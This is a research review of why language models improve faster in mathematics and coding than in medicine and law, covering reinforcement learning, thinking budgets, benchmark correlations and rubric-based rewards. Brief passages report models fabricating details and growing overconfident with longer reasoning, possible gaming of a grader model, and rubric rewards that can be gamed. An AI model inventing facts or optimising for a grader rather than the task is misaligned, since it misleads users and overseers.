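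The weakness was also easy to repair. When Thapa and colleagues added false starts to about a quarter of the worked solutions that Llama was trained to imitate, it lost 2.8 points instead of 10.8. The training taught it to reconsider without adding any new medical questions.

### Reinforcement learning on medical questions

These experiments led Thapa and colleagues to train two models, called BioMed-R1, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate about 23,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, some of which contained false starts. They then used GRPO to train it on 7,627 hard, reasoning-heavy exam questions. The smaller model reached 58.6% overall, the best result among the medical models of its size that they tested, and the planted answers lowered its score by only about two points.

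In a trial without the false starts, reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on reasoning questions from 47.1% to 49.0%. Its score on knowledge questions rose by more, from 60.5% to 63.6%, even though the model had practiced only on reasoning questions. The knowledge gain needs another explanation, because a right-or-wrong mark on one question can't reveal the fact that a different question asks for.

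*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) examined models with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers had GPT-4o split each model's reasoning into steps and check the medical claim in each step against textbooks. Reinforcement learning raised the share of steps with correct claims by more than ten percentage points. In one example, a patient had lost hearing after chemotherapy. Before reinforcement learning, the model blamed the drug carboplatin and gave the wrong mechanism for it. Afterwards, it correctly identified cisplatin as the cause. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to drop lines of reasoning that relied on false claims, and had not learned new facts.

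So a model can store both a fact and a competing error, and training on questions with checkable answers can make it more likely to give the fact. The kind of training that the verifiability hypothesis emphasizes can therefore improve answers to some questions that seem limited by stored knowledge.

The same study compared the two fields directly. Reinforcement learning alone raised a Qwen model's average accuracy in mathematics from 40.5% to 61.7%, a gain of 21.2 points. In medicine, the gain was about 1.6 points. Both models were rewarded for right answers, though in medicine another model marked them. The mathematics run began with a version of Qwen that already specialized in mathematics, while the medical run began with a general one. The comparison is therefore unfair, but under the knowledge account, a head start in stored knowledge is what matters. When the medical model was first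 trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning added about seven points, from 52.8% to 60.0%.

This is evidence against version 3 of the hypothesis, that checkability itself causes the gains. It comes from single runs on small models, so it is not strong evidence.

A more striking result from *Knowledge or Reasoning?* deserves less weight. The paper also measured how much each step of reasoning raised the probability of the right answer. On four of the five medical tests, a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with the correctness of its claims than with this measure of reasoning. Across all five, the correlation between correct claims and accuracy was 0.998. That figure appears to rest on just four trained models, and with so few points a correlation near 1 isn't surprising.

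### What extra thinking buys

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how thinking time affects accuracy in medicine. They trained Qwen models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions to hard exam questions, then varied the number of tokens each model could use before answering. Accuracy rose with the token limit until around 4,000 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell.

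They also tried to make the models reason for longer by replacing the stop signal with the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to finish. This had helped with mathematics, but in medicine it did little and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. In one case, a model correctly answered that the inferior mesenteric artery stops a horseshoe kidney from rising to its normal position. When forced to continue, it produced a false claim about the anatomy and changed its answer. Another question depended on the fact that the anterior ethmoidal artery branches from the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples lacked this fact, and it got the question wrong despite writing the longest reasoning of the three models. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 23,000 examples both answered it quickly.

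These cases fit the account well, but Huang and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The early flattening may also have occurred because the models were trained on short solutions and so never learned to use a large token budget. Most of the medical solutions they imitated were around 1,000 tokens long, while those in a similar mathematics collection ran from about 2,500 to more than 15,000.

In *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more models, from 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters, on 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions. They limited thinking to 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, or set no limit. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, until the gains faded somewhere between 256 and 512 tokens. Smaller models gained 15 to 20 points in total and larger ones 5 to 10.

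Going from 1 token to 256 takes eight doublings. If the whole gain came by 256 tokens, an assumption that slightly overstates the rate, the smaller models gained about two points per doubling and the larger ones about one. The formula that Bi and colleagues fitted to their data implies 5.5 points per doubling. That would add up to 44 points by 256 tokens, more than twice the largest gain they report, so the totals are a safer guide. Zhao and colleagues ran a comparable test on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about general facts.

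| Study | Models | Questions | Budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Smaller models | Medical | 0 to 256 | 15–20 | about 2 |
| Bi and colleagues | Larger models | Medical | 0 to 256 | 5–10 | about 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | General facts | 256 to 1,024 | over 6 | over 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | General facts | 1,024 to 2,048 | none | 0 |

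The gains on general facts may not be a counterexample, because Zhao and colleagues attribute them to small budgets that cut the models off before they had finished reasoning. Bi and colleagues also cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning short, so part of the early rise in medicine may have the same cause.

The easiest medical set in Bi and colleagues' study was routine cardiovascular questions, and the hardest was neurology questions for senior specialists. With unlimited thinking, Qwen3-235B scored 88.5% on the first and 59.5% on the second. Cardiovascular scores flattened early as thinking increased, while neurology scores kept rising for longer. But even if the model went on gaining one percentage point each time its thinking doubled, it would need about forty more doublings, or roughly a trillion times as much thinking, to answer all the neurology questions correctly.

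Thinking does help with some hard medical questions. In one of the study's examples, a man's eyes are stuck pointing down toward his nose after a brain hemorrhage. The right answer is damage to the part of the midbrain that moves the eyes up, which leaves the downward pull unopposed, though it is tempting to blame the part that moves them down. Of the 11 models, 4 answered correctly with no thinking, 6 with 256 tokens of it, 10 with 512 and all 11 with 1,024. The models evidently knew the facts, but most needed to think before they could use them. This is a single question that the researchers picked, but it shows what a medical question limited by reasoning looks like. Bi and colleagues did not sort their questions by kind, so their averages combine questions like this with questions about plain facts.

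Outside medicine, the split is clearer and the models are stronger. Zhao and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5, three sets of factual questions and no search tools. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, thinking helped some models more. GPT-5 gained three to five points from low to medium effort, but no more at high effort.

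Instead, longer reasoning often made models more likely to guess. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined. In one case, it guessed that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005," made up supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

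*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behavior in medicine. The researchers gave 20 models 2,116 Chinese medical texts, half correct and half containing one error, and asked the models to find the errors. The main score, F1, combines the share of flagged errors that are real (precision) with the share of real errors that the model finds (recall). When they made the 32-billion-parameter m1 model think for longer, its F1 fell from 0.508 to 0.493. They attribute the fall to models inventing errors as they think for longer. But the change is small, and a general reasoning model of the same size improved slightly, from 0.311 to 0.332.

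Debates between several copies of a model provide better evidence. DeepSeek-R1 on its own flagged 91% of the faulty texts, but its precision was so low that it must also have flagged about 75% of the correct ones. After a debate, it flagged 96% of the faulty texts and about 84% of the correct ones. These rates overstate how readily the model normally flags texts, because He and colleagues had removed every text that all seven models in a screening group, including DeepSeek-R1, judged correctly. The increase from about 75% to 84% still shows that more discussion without new information can make a model worse at recognizing a true statement.

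Medical professionals who reviewed DeepSeek-R1's mistakes attributed 76% of them to insufficient medical knowledge. This seems to directly support the idea that stored knowledge is the limit, but the category is very broad. It includes cases where the model's explanation contradicted its own verdict, which sounds more like a reasoning failure.

### Looking things up

If models lack facts, developers can let them search for the missing information. In retrieval, a program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. This should make missing knowledge less of a limit. It should also make thinking time useful again, since the model would have new information to reason about.

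Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many tokens, but its accuracy didn't change and its wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points. This is what the account predicts, although the questions were not medical.

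In medicine, the benefit depends heavily on what the search finds. In the MedFact experiments, He and colleagues gave models three related passages for each text:

| Model | No passages (F1) | Passages from journals and guidelines (F1) | Passages from the test's own source (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| XiaoYi, a Chinese medical model | 0.676 | 0.683 | 0.705 |

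Three medical professionals averaged 0.701, so the best passages brought XiaoYi level with them. But those passages came from the same pool of texts that He and colleagues had used to build the test, so a search could return something close to the answer. The journals and guidelines, a more realistic source, helped much less. They reduced the share of real errors that DeepSeek-R1 found from 76% to 71%. He and colleagues think that loosely related passages made the models more likely to accept false statements.

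Thapa and colleagues tried retrieval with Llama, and the result fits the account less well. For each question, a program found two similar exam questions with worked solutions. With the best collection of solutions, Llama scored 57.3% on knowledge questions and 43.5% on reasoning questions, compared with 56.9% and 40.7% when it was only told to think step by step. Retrieval therefore added 0.4 points on the knowledge questions, where the model supposedly lacked a fact, and 2.8 points on the reasoning questions. But a worked solution to a different question is a better guide to method than to facts, so this was a weak test of whether looking up facts helps.

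The knowledge limit seems to shrink when a model can search, but the size of the effect in medicine is uncertain. The limit also shrinks as models grow. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 examples. The smaller model averaged 57.8% across their tests and the larger one 68.2%. They attribute much of the difference to the larger model's richer medical knowledge.

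The medical evidence is old and comes mostly from small models. The training experiments all used models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and even the larger models in these studies date from 2025. GPT-5 appears only in the tests of general facts. Limited stored knowledge is a good explanation for why a small model that answers from memory stops improving on medical exams. It is a much weaker explanation for any gap that remains in a large model with a good search tool, unless the missing facts can't be looked up, such as a symptom the patient forgot to mention.

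## The case that general ability or developers' choices explain the pattern

A model's knowledge depends on what its developers chose to train it on, and they have heavily favored some fields. According to the investment account, this is the main reason for uneven progress. Models improve where companies spend money and collect data, and checkable answers matter mostly because they attract that spending. The general-ability account gives developers' choices a smaller role. It holds that a single ability underlies all the scores, so every field improves as that ability grows, and mathematics just reached a high level sooner. If either account is right, version 3 of the verifiability hypothesis, which says that checkability itself causes the difference, is at best badly incomplete.

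### How one ability could produce uneven scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that shows how a single ability could put mathematics years ahead of law. In this formula, which Epoch AI applied to mathematics tests, a score depends on the model's ability, the test's difficulty and the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. The same method is behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the measures in which Epoch AI found an acceleration. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, with OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, about halfway between them at 2.16.

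Now imagine two tests from different fields, one with a difficulty of 1.60 and the other with a difficulty of 2.65, both with a slope of 3. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 50% | 4% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 84% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 96% | 50% |

As the same ability rises, the easier test gains more at first and the harder one gains more later. Between GPT-4 and o1-mini, the easier test gains 34 points and the harder one 15, so the first field seems to be improving faster. Between o1-mini and GPT-5, the gains are 12 and 31 points. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, so scores on the harder test would trail by about two years. A lag in law would then close without any special effort.

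The formula fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Ho and colleagues estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores. If models did badly at legal work because developers had no checkable answers to train on, a legal test would get a high difficulty rating, and the formula would fit just as well. A single number can therefore summarize the scores well without showing why some tests are hard.

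### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage of its write-up swaps these figures, but the rest of the text fits only the version given here.) So a model's rank in coding predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as a second mathematics test would.

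A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The second component does the same for the variation the first doesn't capture.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the scores. Epoch AI filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may make the models look a little more alike than they are.

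The second component is much weaker, and only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models rank high on it if they do well at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at video questions and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Claude, so the component was jokingly named "Claudiness." The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component seems to separate models by company rather than by strength. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which Claude models beat the formula's predictions on a coding test and fell short on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They call this weak evidence that companies optimize for different things.

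### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these correlations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies pay to improve all of these abilities.

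Earlier AI systems provide precedents for both narrow and general ability. Google's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

A made-up example shows why correlations can't distinguish the two worlds. Three companies have budgets of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and each spends half on mathematics and half on medicine. In the contingent world, training in one field does nothing for the other, but the richest company still comes first in both fields and the poorest last, so the rank correlation between the fields is 1. It would also be 1 in the deep world, where a single ability drives both scores. The results would differ if one company stopped paying for medicine but kept training in mathematics. Its medical scores would stall in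 the contingent world and keep rising with its mathematics scores in the deep world.

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. A year later, Claude was the model behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That improvement could have come from greater general ability alone, or Anthropic could have started investing in mathematics.

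Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialized data, including practice tasks for particular industries, is better evidence that models improve in a field because developers choose to train them for it. If training in one field reliably improved all the others, much of that spending would be unnecessary. Even this evidence is not decisive, because companies might pay for specialized data and get broad improvement as well.

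One possible test is to give models an unusual benchmark they have not seen and check whether their scores track general capability. But outsiders don't know what a company's training data contained, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

### What the correlations leave out

The general-ability account's most interesting prediction is about law and medicine, but we can learn little about either field from these statistics. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other," so a correlation "across categories" often compares one technical subject with another. The twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the first component's weight cover mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and games, and none is a legal or clinical test. Most have automatic scoring. As Wei argued, hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few scores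 to correlate with the rest.

The correlations are also probably too high. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test. One of its datasets runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and GPT-2 XL would score lower on any sensible benchmark. Some pairs of benchmarks also share very few models. The minimum was five, and with that many, two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

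Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release dates. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% psychologists usually find in people's scores on mental tests. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The first component still captured 77%, so models that were good for their date on one test tended to be good for their date on the others. But this does not adjust for budgets, and a well-funded model may beat its contemporaries on every test because its developer paid to improve it in every area tested.

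Krakauer also looked for a change over time, using four of the benchmarks:

| Models released | Number of models | Share captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After reasoning models arrived in September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's suggestion that companies' models have begun to specialize is plausible, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. With only four models and four tests, random scores would also give a first component of roughly 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second dimension.

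After subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark data, Krakauer found that seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, and the average correlation across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer attributes this to specialized abilities that the general factor had hidden. But most of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what is left after subtracting their common part must sum to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation near −0.25.

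Two positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics was still correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school word problems were correlated with short programming tasks. Checkability can't explain why the two mathematics tests ended up in different groups, since both have answer keys. However, the correlation between competition mathematics and science was unstable, falling from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second.

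A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model four abilities instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicts left-out scores much better than using one. The extension also places people on the same scales, which makes the need for more than one ability obvious. Most people solve the abstract puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

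So one dimension isn't enough, but the number four is tentative. Only about 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, for example that newer models in a family usually improve. The axes also don't separate checkable work from judgment. Recall-heavy biology questions and research-level mathematics fall on the same axis.

### Where developers spend their effort

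The best-known version of the investment account comes from Karpathy, who had earlier put most of the weight on verifiability. In a post from April, Karpathy (2026) wrote that revenue and the size of the market determine what leading companies put into their reinforcement learning data, but was "not 100% satisfied" with this account. A language model wrote a summary of Karpathy's talk from the same month, and Karpathy checked and posted it. The summary contains a rough formula:

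capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

If the factors are literally multiplied together, a value near zero for any one of them prevents a spike, however large the others are. That is probably too strict, since models became very good at fluent prose with no automatic check for it. The factors also affect each other. A valuable field attracts companies' attention, and they then buy data for it. Checkability makes all of this cheaper, so the factors' contributions are hard to separate.

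This makes the investment account partly compatible with the verifiability hypothesis. Suppose a company trains its model on mathematics because grading costs much less there than for legal memos. The checker then causes the gains by influencing where the company spends its money. Both accounts fit that history, but they imply different results if a company paid for the legal grading anyway. If effort explains the gains, law should gain about as much as mathematics, and version 2 of the hypothesis, that checkable fields gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning, would be false.

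Karpathy gives two examples of skills that improved because developers paid attention to them. One is counting the letters in the word "strawberry," which models got wrong until developers fixed it, even though the answer had always been trivial to check. The other is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy thinks this was mainly because OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to the text for the first stage of training, though some people took the improvement as a sign of growing general ability.

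A program can check the result of a chess game just as well whichever model is playing, so checkability alone can't explain why GPT-4 improved. The first stage of training also works by prediction, so the model could have learned from the games without being rewarded for winning. But GPT-4 was stronger in many other ways, and Karpathy does not compare it with a copy trained without the extra chess games, so some of the improvement might have happened without them.

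### Removing the hacking data from Kimi

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published something closer to that missing comparison in October 2026, when it introduced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company was about to let anyone download the model and did not want to give hackers a powerful new tool. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept the model's general coding skills.

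*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, which had a recently disclosed security flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and make the program run code the model had chosen, with the usual defenses switched on. Success is easy to check because the model's code either runs or doesn't.

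Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for three versions:

| Version | Tasks solved | Successes per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without the hacking data | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking data | 90.5% | 9.5 |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The tasks were still just as checkable, so data coverage mattered.

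Even so, the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3, measured in percentage points. Percentage points can mislead near the top of a scale. If we instead compare the logarithms of successes per failure, as Ho and colleagues' formula does, the model kept about 73%. It still solves 81% of these tasks, which fits poorly with the rest of Karpathy's account, that models "fly" on material in their training data and struggle outside it.

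The remaining skill probably comes from general coding. Someone who can find and fix a memory error in a large program already knows much of what it takes to exploit one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with far more second-stage training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, and reports gains in every domain. This looks like the deep world, at least for neighboring skills, but hacking is so close to programming that the result is weak evidence about whether programming would help with a legal memo.

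The 9.5-point difference may also understate the effect of data coverage. Moonshot started from K3, so the new model kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Some useful material probably also remained in the general coding data, since repairing flaws overlaps with exploiting them. A model that had never seen security material might do much worse.

The comparison also doesn't show what kind of data made the difference. Moonshot removed text and practice tasks together, so the model may have lost facts about security, practice at using them, or both. If the practice mattered most, the result fits the verifiability hypothesis very well, because the removed tasks are the kind that can supply a checkable reward. To test version 3, Moonshot would have had to keep the data and make the checker less reliable.

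K3's low starting score may be another effect of missing data. K3 did well on general benchmarks but trailed leading American models badly at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on answers from Claude, which would contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic's safety filters block such requests. This is a guess, and it builds on an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot had copied from an Anthropic model. If it's right, K3 was weak at a highly checkable skill because its training data contained little about it. But K3.1 Pro then more than doubled K3's score without Moonshot adding the missing material, so general training must have made up for much of what was missing.

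## The case that judgment can be made checkable

Moonshot could measure hacking skill easily because an attack either works or fails. Nobody has such a simple test for a legal memo or a treatment plan, but people can try to build one. Experts can break their judgment down into points that a grader can mark, and programmers can write parts of the law as code. On this view, how checkable a field is depends on how much work people have put into checking it. If law and medicine have lagged for lack of good checks, the lag should shrink as people build them.

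This view agrees with the verifiability hypothesis that models improve when developers can reward good answers, but it holds that such rewards are possible in law and medicine too.

### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, like the marking scheme for an exam essay. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models in medicine and science. In the ideal version, training works like this:

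1. Experts write criteria for each question and give each criterion a weight.
2. The model answers the question several times.
3. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0).
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer met and divides by the total weight. The result is a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and adjusts the model, just as it does in mathematics.

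An ordinary answer key is a rubric with a single criterion.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. The table shows four of the rubric's seven criteria in shortened form. The last one shown is negative, so an answer earns its weight by avoiding the mistake it describes. The weights are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential points (1.0), important points (0.7) and pitfalls (0.9).

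| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full 780 mEq correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
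| **Weight in GRPO** | | +1.27 | +0.56 | −0.46 | −1.37 |

Answer D could harm the patient, yet this rubric ranks it slightly above a blank page, which would score 0.9 / 3.6 = 0.25 for avoiding the mistake and meeting no other criterion. Raising the weight of the negative criterion above 1.0 would fix that, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

Because the rubric gives partial credit, GRPO can train the model to favor B over D even if the model never produces a perfect answer. Rubrics can help in mathematics for a similar reason. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics that penalize bad reasoning steps even when the final answer is right. It also reports an experiment in which combining checkable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

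### Attempts too poor to rank

Partial credit may also change which tasks seem checkable. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 blog post, describes a test in which 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper. In the experiment, a small image classifier has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The author wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

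Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed to meet all the requirements, so pass-or-fail grading would have shown no progress for years and then a sudden jump. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 got neither the classifier nor the game right. OpenAI's o1 built a genuine version of the game in one of its three attempts. The next models were mostly correct but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the lying player cooperate with the honest one. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

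The author concludes that the task would have looked unsuitable for training with checkable rewards in 2023, because the attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have told them apart. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Some legal and medical tasks may look uncheckable today for the same reason.

This is a good argument, but the experiment covers a single task, which is mostly programming. The author could also write the requirements because a published paper already described the correct result. No published paper settles whether a contract term is reasonable, and judges would keep disagreeing about it no matter how good the models' attempts became.

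### Results in medicine

Gunjal and colleagues didn't have enough rubrics written by experts, so they had GPT-4o write them from reference answers for about 20,000 medical questions. They then trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a simple mark from 1 to 10. The grader for that version read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so no program added up the weights of the individual criteria.

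A smaller experiment helps show where the improvement came from. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used to mark training answers | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8 |
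| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the grader a good answer added 7.8 points. Using a rubric, written either by doctors or by a model working from a good answer, added another three or four. So most of the benefit came from telling the grader what a good answer looks like, and less came from the rubric's list format. The doctors' rubrics worked no better than the model's. This is encouraging for the view that judgment can be made checkable, because experts can supply good answers faster than they can write a detailed rubric for each question.

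But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The same method raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms. That gain is harder to dismiss because the questions have an answer key, but it is much smaller.

### Training models for legal work

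The legal results come from much stronger models. In June 2026, Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, announced that it had worked with the legal AI company Harvey to train GLM-5.1, an open model. They used Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model writes legal documents from a client's files. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* and Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) give the same results for 180 tasks that the model had not trained on:

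| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met (criterion pass rate) | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Tasks with every criterion met (all-pass rate) | 5.9% | 12.6% |

Strict completion therefore also more than doubled, but only from about 11 tasks in 180 to about 23. The two companies had also improved the software that gives the model its tools. Applied Compute found that the new software alone made little difference to GLM-5.1, so the gain seems to come from training.

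Harvey traced much of the gain to three changes in the model's behavior. The model began to produce a finished document every time, which turned 185 criteria from failures into passes. It passed another 243 because it became more exact; for example, it stopped rounding 1.9 to 2 in the middle of a calculation. It passed 70 more because it invented fewer facts about the source documents. Together these make 498 criteria, compared with a net gain of about 600 across the whole test.

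So most of the improvement seems to be in things that are fairly easy to check, such as whether the document exists and whether its numbers are right. Harvey considers this real legal competence, which is fair up to a point, since a lawyer who makes up evidence or never delivers the memo is a bad lawyer. But these gains are weak evidence that the model got better at weighing a contested argument. Neither company reports asking lawyers to compare the model's work before and after training.

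Harvey later trained another model, Harvey Tenet, starting from Kimi K3. The training reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and added a bonus for a perfect answer. The all-pass rate rose by nine percentage points, to almost twice K3's. The rate rose by two points on a related test of contract work.

Tenet also beat K3 on two legal tests that it hadn't trained on, which suggests that its gains extend beyond one benchmark. But the comparison on one of them, APEX Agents, favors Tenet. Harvey ran Tenet with its own software but used K3's published score, and that software alone raises K3 from 58.8% to 67.5%. On the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, Tenet scored 36.8% and K3 scored 36.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both legal projects are consistent with the view that rubric training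 made the models much better at working through a client's files but improved their legal reasoning less.

### Writing the law as code

Rubric training still relies on a language model to grade each answer. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose to remove that weakness by translating the law into a formal language, so that a program can check legal work much as Lean checks proofs.

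Their language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes. A statute often states a general rule and then lists exceptions, and Catala code has the same structure. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If no exception applies and the general rule's condition holds, it returns the general rule's result. If two exceptions apply, it reports a conflict, which may reveal an ambiguity in the statute. If nothing applies, it reports a gap.

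German legal deadlines are a good example because the rules leave little room for judgment. Suppose an event on January 31, 2026 starts a one-month deadline. Counting begins the next day, and the deadline would end on February 31. That date doesn't exist, so the law moves the deadline back to February 28. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves forward to Monday, March 2. A program can do each step, and another can prove that no input produces a deadline earlier than the event that started it.

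The checker would also supply a training reward. A model would translate the same statute into code several times, and each translation would earn one of three rewards:

- Full marks if the code is well formed and passes a set of tests, which people would take from legal commentaries and worked examples.
- Partial credit if the code is well formed but fails a test.
- Zero if the code is not well formed, for example because it adds a date to a sum of money.

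GRPO would then strengthen the better translations. This trains a model to translate statutes, which is useful but much narrower than advising a client.

For questions of judgment, the checker can verify only the structure of an argument. When US courts ask whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, they consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker could confirm that an analysis covers all five in the right order, but not whether growing marijuana for personal use is "economic." Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this and leave reasoning by analogy, such as arguing from one precedent to a similar case, for future work. They have not yet tested the system against other legal AI.

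They also admit that the code may state the wrong rule, in which case the checker will verify wrong conclusions. The false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem has the same problem. Their claim that models can't game the reward therefore seems too strong, because code can pass every test and still misstate the law in a case that no test covers.

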